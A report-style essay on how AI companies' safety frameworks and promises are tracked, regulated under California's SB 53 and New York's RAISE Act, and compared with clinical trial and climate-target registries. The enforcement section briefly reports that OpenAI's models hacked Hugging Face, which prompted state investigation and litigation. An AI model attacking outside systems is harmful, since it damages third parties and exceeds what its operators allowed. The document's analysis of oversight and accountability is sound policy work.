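Businesses can also pay ConductAtlas to alert them to changes. It claims to track 9,467 provisions across 59 AI platforms and to check for changes daily where it can. Its archive is free. It advertises coverage of safety frameworks but seems to cover terms of service and privacy policies much more fully. Of the ten changes on its home page in mid-October 2026, six were to privacy policies, three to terms of service and one to a usage policy. It listed one document for Google DeepMind but had indexed no provisions from it. In May, it had indexed no provisions from xAI's safety policy either, although it offered paid alerts for changes to that document. This focus makes sense for customers who mainly worry about their data and contracts, but someone following safety commitments would need another source.

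The trackers can be hard to find. In mid-2025, someone applying for a grant to build new ones asked on an online forum which already existed. They had found the Midas Project's Seoul tracker, AI Lab Watch and SaferAI's ratings of companies' risk management. They had missed Watchtower, which came up in the replies along with the Future of Life Institute's new index. If someone planning to build trackers didn't know about Watchtower, a journalist or a legislator's aide could easily miss it too. By that September, Stein-Perlman had stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch.

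## Publication required by law

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and to justify any material change to it. New York will require the same from 1 January 2027, and under a European Union code of practice, companies send documents to a regulator. Companies have written new documents in response, but none of these measures creates a public collection of frameworks and their past versions, so readers still have to visit each company's website or rely on unofficial trackers.

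### California's SB 53

The duty to publish a framework applies to "large frontier developers". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines these as companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

An outsider may struggle to check either condition, because the law doesn't require a company to publish its training compute or declare that it is covered. The law does require California's Department of Technology to recommend any updates to these definitions by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders could verify which companies are covered.

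A covered company must "clearly and conspicuously publish on its internet website" a framework on ten subjects, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a copy of the section now in force. The subjects include danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights and risks from the company's own use of its models. The law doesn't define "conspicuously", so it is unclear whether a link at the bottom of a page is enough.

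The company must also follow its framework. But the framework only has to describe how the company "approaches" each subject, so a vague description may satisfy the law. This helps explain Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use, even though internal use is one of the ten subjects.

Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year. If a company makes a "material modification", it must publish the new framework and a justification for the change within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define this term. Dropping a promise to pause would surely count and correcting a typo would not, but many changes fall in between, and the company is the first to decide which are material.

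The 30-day deadline also allows the published framework to be out of date. If a company loosens a safeguard on 1 March and releases a model under the new rule on 10 March, it can wait until 31 March to publish the new framework. For the three weeks after the release, readers would judge it against a version no longer in force.

The law also requires a "transparency report" when a company releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one. In it, large developers have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and anything else they did to follow their framework. The scorers of the White House pledge often couldn't find this evidence. A company can include the report in a system card or model card, so a search of its website for "transparency report" may find nothing even though the company has complied.

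Each report must also give people a way to contact the developer. A watchdog could use it to ask about unclear promises, although the law doesn't require the company to answer.

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted information for five years. There is no similar rule for old versions of a framework, so a company can delete a published framework once it has replaced it.

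A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, fails to report a serious incident, or breaks its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue under this law, so a watchdog that finds a violation has to persuade the attorney general to act.

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, argues that $1 million does little to deter companies worth hundreds of billions. She is right about a single violation, but the law doesn't specify how to count violations. The total could be much larger if a court counted each model or each day separately.

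### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, available from the New York State Senate, copies much of California's law, including its thresholds for computing power and revenue, its ten subjects, its requirement that companies publish on their own websites, and its 30-day deadline to publish and justify a material change. Like California's law, it doesn't define "material modification".

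New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. A framework that is just specific enough for California might therefore be too vague for New York. No court has had a chance to decide this, because New York's Act is not yet in force.

The penalties also rise for repeat offenders, from up to $1 million for a first violation to up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, only the attorney general can seek them.

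The most useful addition for outsiders is a register of companies. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the state. The statement must list every name under which the company does business, its addresses and its main owners. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes, and faces a penalty of $1,000 a day if it doesn't file.

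The state must then publish a list of the companies that have filed. This would answer one of the hardest questions under California's law, which is whom it binds. If the state also publishes each company's other names, the list could help with cases like xAI and SpaceXAI. The Act requires the state to leave out contact details but not these names.

In September 2026, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that registration would begin in November. The registration portal has since opened, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. DIGIT, an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, runs the scheme.

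It is less clear whether the state will collect the frameworks themselves. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review frameworks "submitted by companies". The Act doesn't require companies to submit them, but it allows DIGIT to consider such a rule, along with other publication requirements, if this would help safety and transparency. DIGIT could therefore create a central collection without a new law, but it would have to require submission and publish what it received.

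### The EU code of practice

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI gives the public less information than the two American laws do. Companies can choose to sign it to show that they meet duties in the EU's AI Act. Signatories send their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, while the public gets summaries.

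Gallagher describes the code's obligations as similar to those in California and New York. This is fair for writing and following a framework, but it could mislead readers about publication. The AI Office may have a better collection of safety documents than any outsider, but a journalist who can read only the summaries can't tell whether a safeguard missing from a summary is also missing from the full document.

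### Where a reader has to look

None of the three arrangements gives the public a central place to read every framework and its earlier versions. The two American laws compare as follows:

| Question | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Where must a company publish its framework? | On its own website | On its own website |
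| What must it publish after a material change? | The new framework and a justification, within 30 days | The same |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Is there an official public list of covered companies? | No | Yes, of those that have registered |
| Is there an official public collection of frameworks? | No | No, though DIGIT could require companies to send theirs |
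| Must old versions stay public? | No | No |

Large developers send California and New York regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and companies report serious safety incidents to both states. These documents are confidential and exempt from the states' public records laws. California will publish an annual report on incidents from 2027 and New York from 2028, but the figures will be anonymised and combined, so readers won't be able to match an incident to a company's promise.

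The laws may also lead companies to create better records than the public ones. The National Law Review's guide advises them to assign an owner to each commitment in their framework and keep evidence of how their tests and safeguards influenced decisions. A company that did this would have its own list of commitments, but neither law would require it to publish the list.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

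Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. Anthropic explains on its Transparency Hub that the compliance framework is for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the scaling policy is voluntary and reflects what the company believes best practice should be, even where this goes beyond or differs from the law.

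| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| First version | December 2025 | September 2023 |
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research, including AI development |
| What follows when a model becomes more dangerous | Risk tiers and an "approach to mitigations" | More safeguards on security and deployment, but since version 3.0 no commitment to pause |
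| If Anthropic breaks it | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No penalty under SB 53 for the breach itself, if only the other document counts |
| If Anthropic materially changes it | It must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | No deadline under SB 53, on the same assumption |

A reader who finds the hub can tell which document is which, but the documents' names alone don't help much. SB 53 calls the required document a "frontier AI framework" but doesn't require companies to use that name or to label the document as the legally binding one. A line at the top of each document saying whether it is the legally binding one would solve this.

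The hub also doesn't specify which of the two documents is the framework that Anthropic promised in Seoul. It discusses both under one heading and lists the Seoul commitments as related. METR treats the scaling policy as that framework in its index, which makes sense because the policy existed at the time. If so, Anthropic's promise to governments rests on a document that the company describes as voluntary, while the document with legal force came later and has a different purpose.

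Staff could run into the same confusion. The hub describes an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the scaling policy. SB 53 requires large developers to let employees who deal with serious safety risks anonymously report violations of the law, which would include breaches of the compliance framework. Anthropic may well offer this, but the passage mentions only the scaling policy.

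### The Midas Project's criticism

Gallagher calls this arrangement a "dual-track system". The scaling policy has detailed commitments that are not legally binding, while the compliance framework is binding but vague. She says the framework sets out risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because the company designed it to be easy to comply with.

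Anthropic's own summary gives her some support, since an "approach to mitigations" is looser than a promise to apply particular ones. But the compliance framework covers some risks that the scaling policy's current thresholds do not: cyberattacks, nuclear threats and harmful manipulation.

SB 53 encourages companies to keep their legal frameworks separate from their voluntary commitments. A company risks a penalty if it falls short of an ambitious promise in its legal framework, but not if it made the same promise in a voluntary document. A careful lawyer would therefore advise keeping the legal document modest. Without a second document, Anthropic might have weakened the scaling policy to reduce its legal risk, and the public would have lost the more detailed version.

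The law may still apply in part to the voluntary document. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they concern. If Anthropic claimed to have followed its scaling policy when it knew it hadn't, the attorney general could argue that the claim was illegal. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

Anthropic's scaling policy probably does not also count as a "frontier AI framework", although the question is untested. The law defines the term as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the policy quite well. But the law refers to a developer's framework in the singular, and Anthropic has chosen another document as its framework.

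### How the commitment to pause disappeared

Version 3.0 of the scaling policy came out in February 2026. Gallagher describes the earlier versions as "if-then" commitments, under which Anthropic would put a matching safeguard in place or pause if a model reached a certain level of ability. The new version dropped the commitment to pause.

Gallagher gives two explanations from people at the company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that the old version created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force a slowdown while competitors kept building. He didn't believe the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he considered it real. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were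 "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky's argument is a stronger reason than Kaplan's to think the change could improve safety. A rule that attaches severe consequences to one test result gives a company a reason to avoid that result, and its staff may judge the evidence more honestly if less depends on it. Competition, Kaplan's reason, may be a good explanation of why Anthropic changed the policy, but it was also the main reason to doubt the original promise. Gallagher notes that the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

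Gallagher also presents the change as part of an effort to minimise Anthropic's legal obligations. This is less convincing, because Anthropic removed the pause from the voluntary document two months after publishing a separate one for SB 53, and neither of the explanations she quotes mentions legal liability.

Outsiders now have Anthropic's risk reports instead of an automatic pause. According to the hub, these include the company's decisions about whether to continue developing and deploying its systems in light of the risks. The reports could give readers more of the company's reasoning than a simple threshold did. But it is much harder to show that a judgement about overall risk was wrong than to check whether Anthropic had paused after a model crossed a threshold.

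The hub is a poor place to learn about the change. It states that Anthropic updated the policy in February 2026 "to reflect our current understanding of AI" but does not mention the pause. Someone who read only that sentence would have no reason to look up the older versions on METR's list.

If the scaling policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, SB 53 would have required the company to publish a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could still have dropped the pause, because the law doesn't prevent companies from weakening their promises. Gallagher regards this as a gap in the law. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom she cites, thinks the lack of prescribed standards is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best ones. Both views are compatible with a stronger duty of notice that also covers voluntary frameworks.

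### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI also has two documents, its Preparedness Framework and the newer Frontier Governance Framework. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes the latter as aligning OpenAI's safety practices with legal requirements, including SB 53 and the EU code. It seems to play the same role as Anthropic's compliance framework.

ConductAtlas' description doesn't establish whether the Preparedness Framework is now voluntary in the way Anthropic's scaling policy is. The governance framework might stand alone, in which case OpenAI could argue that only the governance framework's contents are binding under SB 53. Or it might require OpenAI to follow the Preparedness Framework, which would give both documents legal force.

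In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the document that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow. Before making a similar accusation about a newer model, a watchdog would need to establish which document was OpenAI's legal framework on the release date.

ConductAtlas' record also shows that a change notice is not always informative. On 12 July 2026 the service logged a change to the governance framework, with "2 sentences modified". The page's title had disappeared from the opening line and a loading indicator had appeared in the introduction. OpenAI may not have edited anything, because a program that copies a page before it has finished loading could produce the same result. ConductAtlas rated the change low in severity and explained that the content was the same. It had logged another minor change two days earlier.

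A legally required justification would be more useful than an alert like this, because the company has to explain why it changed its rules. But the law requires one only for material changes, so an independent monitor is still the best way to notice a change that a company wrongly treats as minor.

### Changes and enforcement so far

The clearest effect of SB 53 is that companies publish more documents. Anthropic wrote a new framework for the law, xAI adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk in its December 2025 framework, and OpenAI has its governance framework. Large developers also have to publish risk summaries with new frontier models, a practice that used to be voluntary. But readers now have to work out which of a company's documents is legally binding.

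Enforcement is harder to assess. In August 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the July attack in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and was continuing to monitor the industry's compliance with state laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organisations and published its findings.

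California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the claims involve public nuisance and a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices.

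Those claims don't depend on SB 53, which has its own penalties for failing to publish a framework or follow one. The lawsuit can be cited as the first enforcement of SB 53 only if the complaint also includes a claim under that law. No penalty under SB 53 seems to have been announced by late November 2026.

Bonta's allegations are about how OpenAI tested its models, but SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company makes a model available to others, and giving it to someone mainly for evaluation doesn't count. Companies send their summaries of risks from internal use to the state in confidence. For an unreleased model, an outsider may therefore have only the company's framework and no evidence of whether the company followed it.

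Federal law could also remove these duties, because SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. If Congress followed that recommendation, companies could take their compliance frameworks offline, leaving only copies that someone had saved.

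New York is preparing to enforce its own law. Its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, the day after California's lawsuit. Outsiders will first be able to check which companies have registered. According to The Paypers, the state may take action against companies that don't register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how.

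## What registries in other fields achieved

Other fields have tried several measures that AI commitments lack, and researchers have measured some of the results. Many clinical trials in the United States have a public record and a legal deadline for reporting results, yet sponsors (the organisations responsible for the trials) met the deadline for only 41% of them. Companies' climate targets for 2020 had a deadline but little follow-up, and almost a third disappeared without a stated outcome. A ranking of technology companies gave campaigners useful material, but it is unclear how much it changed the companies' conduct.

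### How a trial gets a number and a due date

The US government's trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. It gives each trial a record with its own number, so journals, regulators and critics can all refer to the same trial even if its title changes. The registry had more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, though reporting there is not legally required for most of them.

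Researchers have two strong reasons to register clinical trials. Since 2005, a group of medical journals has refused to publish trials that were not on a registry before the first participant enrolled, as *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* explains. In 2007, a US law, the FDA Amendments Act (FDAAA), made registration compulsory for many trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, the law requires sponsors to register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and submit summary results within 12 months of its "primary completion date", the day of the last participant's final visit for the main outcome.

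The due date depends on an event in the trial, so anyone with the trial's record can work it out. By contrast, the deadline for companies that joined the Seoul pledge late is still unclear.

For the law's first decade, compliance was hard to check because people disagreed about which trials it covered. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) reports that a 2016 rule resolved most of the disagreement by linking the law's criteria to specific fields in the registry. The rule also allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, to fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each trial with overdue results. Results from the first trials under the rule were due in January 2018.

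### How TrialsTracker finds overdue results

DeVito and his co-authors run a public website, the FDAAA TrialsTracker, that lists overdue trials. It works roughly like this:

1. A program downloads the whole registry.
2. It applies the rule's criteria to each record to find the trials that the law covers.
3. It calculates when results are due and sets aside trials with an official certificate of delay.
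4. It checks whether the sponsor has submitted results.
5. The website names every overdue trial and gives figures for each sponsor, with daily updates.

The researchers gave sponsors the benefit of the doubt. They left out any trial if missing data made it unclear whether it was due, and if a completion date had no day of the month, they assumed the latest possible one. The registry keeps one relevant field secret for commercial reasons, so they also excluded any trial whose status depended on that field. The resulting list is probably too short, but sponsors on it will find it hard to dispute their inclusion.

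The law also helps by making sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their own records, so a sponsor can't excuse a late result by saying it entered the wrong date. But *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites a finding by Jones and colleagues that some researchers deliberately left completed trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid disclosing results. A program that relies on the registry's data would not detect this.

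### How many sponsors reported

On 16 September 2019 the registry held 316,342 trials, of which 4,209 were due to report under the rule. DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors had broken the law on most of them:

| Outcome | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results submitted on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Results submitted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| No results submitted | 1,523 | 36.2% |

Many sponsors missed the deadline by only a few weeks. The median time from completion to submission was 424 days, 59 days over the limit. The researchers give separate figures for trials reported on time and trials reported at all, so that sponsors that were a month late are not grouped with those that never reported.

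Experienced sponsors did much better: after adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers found that the sponsors with the most registered trials had almost 12 times the smallest sponsors' odds of reporting on time. Companies had about three times the odds of universities and other sponsors outside industry and the US government. These differences suggest that much of the failure was due to poor administration rather than a wish to hide results. However, once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%.

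The FDA could have punished all this but apparently didn't. DeVito and colleagues estimate that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no record of any fine or other enforcement action under the rule. An FDA analyst told them in May 2018 that the agency aimed for voluntary compliance without legal action.

### What the law and the tracker contributed

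A legal duty seems to raise reporting even when the regulator doesn't enforce it. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 the universities had 1,468 trials on the American registry that were past the deadline without results, about nine in ten of those due. Only four of them came under the US reporting law, according to the study's tracking data. The trials had registry numbers and completion dates, but hardly any of their sponsors had a legal reason to post results.

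The two groups are not closely comparable. Universities report less often than companies even under the law, and some of the British results may have appeared in journals instead. The tracking data also undercounted the trials required to report, because a US court had ruled that February that the law covers older trials too. Still, the gap between 36% and about 90% unreported is large enough that the legal requirement probably explains part of it.

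Reporting was much better for trials that companies used to get a drug approved. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) compared trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs that fell under the 2007 law with trials that did not. Of the 101 trials that predated the law, 65 were on the registry and 10 had results there. All 41 later trials were registered and had results there, 32 of them within 30 days of the drug's approval.

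The jump from 10% to 100% overstates the law's effect, because sponsors of the older trials couldn't post summary results on the registry until 2008. But 100% is far above the rate for trials in general. The most likely reason is that a company seeking approval needs the regulator's consent and knows that the regulator is reading its trials. AI developers rarely need anything from the people who check their voluntary promises.

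The evidence for the tracker is weaker. The researchers made their method for finding covered trials public in February 2018, but the share of trials reported on time was flat from July 2018 to September 2019. Reporting might have fallen without the tracker, and there was no untracked group for comparison. In the abstract of *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre claim only that public audit "may help". They think reporting will improve only when regulators routinely impose fines and other sanctions.

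The tracker clearly made the failures visible. Before the 2016 rule, researchers who tried to measure compliance included trials that the law didn't cover, so sponsors could dispute the results. Now anyone can look up which trials are overdue and who is responsible. The registry's due dates and the rule's clear criteria made this possible, and automation made it practical to repeat the check every day.

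### Climate targets that expired in 2020

Corporate climate targets are a closer parallel to AI commitments, because companies set them voluntarily and get good publicity for announcing them. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang followed 1,041 companies that had set emissions reduction targets for 2020. They examined whether each company met its target, whether it reported the result, and what happened if it missed.

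| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed the target | 88 | 8% |
| No outcome found | 320 | 31% |

The abstract of the research paper, listed under Lu (2025), has the same counts of missed and disappeared targets.

Of the 721 companies that reported an outcome, 88% met their target. Counting the companies that didn't report, the rate would be 61% if they all missed their targets and 92% if they all met them. They probably did worse than the rest, since companies have good reason to announce a success. But a missing outcome doesn't prove that a company missed its target, just as a zero in the White House scorecard didn't prove that a company had broken its promise.

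*How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) reports that the 2020 target of Finnair, Finland's national airline, was missing from the company's financial statements when that year arrived. By then Finnair had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. A reader who found only the new targets would have thought Finnair ambitious and had no reason to ask about the old one. An AI company can likewise replace a promise in its safety framework before anyone checks whether the company kept it.

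Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 of the 78 acknowledged that they had not fully met the target, and 16 said so in plain terms such as "missing" or "fail to achieve". No company issued a press release about missing its target, but the researchers found 12 articles carrying press releases from companies that had met theirs.

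Only three of the 88 failures got any news coverage, and all three companies had already admitted the failure in their own reports. The researchers found no coverage of the 320 targets that disappeared. Journalists seem to have relied on companies to tell them about outcomes, which works badly when the outcome is embarrassing or the company says nothing.

The researchers also found no significant change in share prices or trading volumes when a company missed its target. Its environmental ratings and media treatment didn't suffer significantly, and shareholders didn't file significantly more proposals. Yet companies got wide coverage for announcing new targets, and ratings agencies treated new targets as a good sign. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target and face little penalty if it later missed it.

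Lu and colleagues suggest that low awareness may explain the lack of consequences. If so, a public list of expired targets could have changed how investors behaved. But investors may not have cared whether a company met a modest target, in which case better information would have made little difference. The study can't separate these explanations, and with only 88 known failures it could also have missed a small effect.

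Because the targets named a year, the researchers could determine which companies were due to report an outcome and count those that did not. CDP, which collects companies' environmental disclosures, was a central source for the targets, which made it easier to find promises that companies had stopped mentioning. But no one asked companies for the outcomes when the targets fell due. The researchers recommend that companies set dates in advance for announcing results, as they already do for earnings, and that monitoring bodies pay particular attention to targets that disappear.

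### The Ranking Digital Rights index

Rebecca MacKinnon founded Ranking Digital Rights in 2013, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance, which ran the project for a time. It scores technology and telecommunications companies on their published policies about privacy and freedom of expression. The 2019 edition covered 24 companies and had 35 indicators (Ranking Digital Rights, 2019). No law requires companies to improve their scores, and the indicators have no due dates, so the ranking's influence has to come from the people who use it.

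In May 2021 the digital rights group Access Now wrote to the heads of 26 companies about their results in the 2020 index. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now and Ranking Digital Rights ask 26 ICT companies* (2021) reports that each letter asked for a public response and a commitment to at least one specific improvement. This is a sensible way to use a scorecard, because a company can ignore a low overall mark more easily than a precise request, and somebody is already watching any commitment the company makes in response.

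Kogen's 2024 study is the best evidence on how the index works in practice. Wang and colleagues report that Kogen examined the 2018 edition using the project's internal documents and interviewed people including representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. The study found that the index helped social movements by giving them newsworthy, flexible information. Journalists can report who ranks first and last, and groups with different aims can each use the scores that suit their campaign.

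This is evidence that the index was useful to campaigners, but not that companies treated their users better. Interviews can reveal how people used a ranking, but they can't show what companies would have done without it. Kogen also concludes that indices help only under certain circumstances.

Changes in scores don't show whether the index changed companies' behavior. In 2019 most companies had improved in at least one area, and many had improved significantly over the previous year. But the European Union's data protection law had taken effect in May 2018, so some companies may have rewritten their policies to comply with it rather than in response to the index. The scores also depend mainly on what companies disclose, so a company can raise its score by publishing a better policy, even if its practices stay the same.

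Later results were less encouraging. Ranking Digital Rights (2025) found that the largest technology companies were stagnating on human rights and in some cases becoming less transparent. X, formerly Twitter, fell from first place to seventh. A decade of public ranking did not prevent this, though it made the decline easy to see.

The choice of indicators also matters. *The politics of internet freedom rankings* argues that internet freedom is "in the eyes of the beholder", meaning the people who design the index. A company that disagrees with their priorities can reasonably dispute its rank. A finding that a trial is overdue is harder to dispute because it depends only on whether results have arrived.

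Ranking Digital Rights also moved from New America, a think tank, to the World Benchmarking Alliance in January 2024, and has since become independent again. Its 2025 ranking of large technology platforms was its first in three years. If a company weakened a policy just after one edition, years could pass before the next edition reflected the change. Such gaps are a serious weakness for anyone using a ranking like this to follow AI developers.

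### What AI commitments have and lack

AI commitments have some of the features that helped in these cases, but seldom all on the same promise:

| Feature | Clinical trials | 2020 climate targets | Ranking Digital Rights | AI safety commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Yes, for trials the law covers | No, companies set them voluntarily | No | For some documents, under laws such as SB 53 |
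| Identifier | A number for every trial | CDP collects targets, but outcomes are scattered | The same indicators for every company | For some whole documents, such as AGORA's entries, but not for most single promises |
| Due date | One year after primary completion | The end of 2020 | None | For a few, such as the Seoul frameworks |
| Automatic list of the overdue | Yes, updated daily | No | No | No |
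| Audience that acts | Journals require registration, and the FDA can fine | Very little | Campaign groups | Watchdogs, some journalists and state attorneys general |

Without identifiers, commitments are harder to track. If each of the eight White House commitments had been numbered, it would have been clear how much had changed when they disappeared from Anthropic's page. Numbers would also let an outsider connect a promise in a blog post with its later version in a framework.

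Most AI companies' safety commitments have no due date, so there is never a missed deadline for journalists to ask about. Exceptions include the Seoul pledge and Anthropic's promise of regular risk reports, which creates a new due date each time a report comes out.

The Seoul deadline also shows that a legal duty isn't always necessary. Probably 11 of the 20 signatories (55%) had published a framework in time, compared with the 41% of trials that reported on time under a law with large fines. The comparison is rough, because 20 prominent companies watched by two governments face more scrutiny than thousands of trial sponsors. A framework can also be vaguer than trial results, which have to contain figures. Still, the Seoul result suggests that a clear request with a date can get a fair number of companies to publish something.

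A legal duty could still help when companies miss such a deadline, because a state attorney general can sue over a breach of SB 53, while critics can only point out the failure. But if nobody brings a case, this power will be no more effective than the FDA's unused fines.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A program can check whether a trial's sponsor has submitted a table of outcomes to a known website. It could similarly check whether an AI company has published a safety framework or released a risk report by the month it promised. But no program could list a promise to "prioritise research on societal risks", one of the vaguer White House commitments, as overdue, because nobody has agreed what would complete it.

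The program checks only whether trial results exist. DeVito and colleagues didn't assess the quality of what sponsors submitted, though they cite earlier research that found it generally high. AI companies have more freedom over what their reports contain, so a similar tracker would probably count some documents with very little content, as a simple count of the Seoul frameworks does.

Many AI promises also apply only if a danger appears, such as a promise to pause development when a model crosses a threshold. These have no due date because the event may never happen. To check such a promise, an outsider has to find out whether the event has happened, but the company usually runs the tests that would show this. A clinical trial's completion date also comes from its sponsor, but the law makes the sponsor responsible for its accuracy.

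The two fields also differ in scale. TrialsTracker needed automation because thousands of trials were due to report results, whereas one person could check 20 Seoul signatories in an afternoon. The harder work for AI commitments is finding them and deciding what each one requires. Trial sponsors do much of the equivalent work when they register, because they have to describe the trial in a fixed form before its results are known.

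## How a monitored ledger of commitments would work

AI companies don't record their promises in a standard form, so whoever keeps a ledger has to do it. Nobody seems to have published a full design for such a ledger, but most of the parts exist. AI Lab Watch showed that one person can collect promises from many companies, and TrialsTracker showed how to list overdue items. ConductAtlas saves policy pages daily, stores each copy with a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) and compares versions clause by clause. A ledger would combine these and add a history of what happened to each promise.

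### What goes in a record

Each commitment would have one record with twelve fields:

| Field | What the keeper enters | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A number that never changes and that nobody reuses | Losing track when a company or document changes its name |
| Exact words | The sentence as published | Paraphrases that drop qualifiers |
| Speaker | Who made the promise, and on whose behalf | Doubt over whether an executive's essay binds the company |
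| Date | When the promise appeared, and when it takes effect | Judging a company by a rule not yet in force |
| Source | The page's address and the place on the page | Searching a long document again |
| Snapshot | A dated copy of the page and its hash | Losing the text when the company edits it |
| Conditions | What has to happen first, and who would know | Treating an "if" as a promise to act now |
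| Due date | A date, a rule for calculating one, or "none" | Promises that are never late |
| Test of fulfilment | What evidence would count | Changing the standard to fit the evidence |
| Status | One label from a fixed list, and the date of the last check | Old verdicts that look current |
| Evidence | Documents for and against, with snapshots | Verdicts that readers can't check |
| Company reply | Its answer, or the date the keeper asked | One-sided records |

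The keeper first has to decide whether a statement is a commitment, which companies don't always make easy. AI Lab Watch urged companies to explain their plans for various situations but to distinguish those plans from binding commitments. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps for slowing AI development, but Anthropic commits only to the first. The other two depend on rival companies and governments. In his November essay, Amodei describes voluntary measures "which we hope to formalize over time", which is an intention. A keeper who logged it as a commitment could later accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise it never made.

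A commitment's conditions need similar care. In the November essay, Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a promise about safety, so it belongs in the ledger. But the record should make clear that the condition is a change in the company's own beliefs, which outsiders would learn of only if Anthropic told them.

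AI Lab Watch suggested a conditional promise for safety measures that are costly and do little good unless everyone adopts them. A company can promise to adopt such a measure once it has assurance that all the other leading developers will too, and it should explain what assurance it would accept. The ledger's keeper could then look for that assurance instead of guessing what the company believes.

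The ledger's keeper should write down what would count as fulfilling a commitment before looking for evidence, because it is tempting to choose a standard that the available documents happen to meet or fail. If the commitment's wording supports both a lenient and a strict reading, the keeper should record both and give a result for each.

### Capturing and comparing the text

The keeper should save the page on the day the promise appears, both as text and as it looks in a browser. They should first open any collapsed sections, since saved copies of Anthropic's commitments page lost the summaries behind its list of pledges. Then they should ask an independent web archive to save the same page. This second copy is especially important for social media posts, because screenshots of a deleted post are easy to fake.

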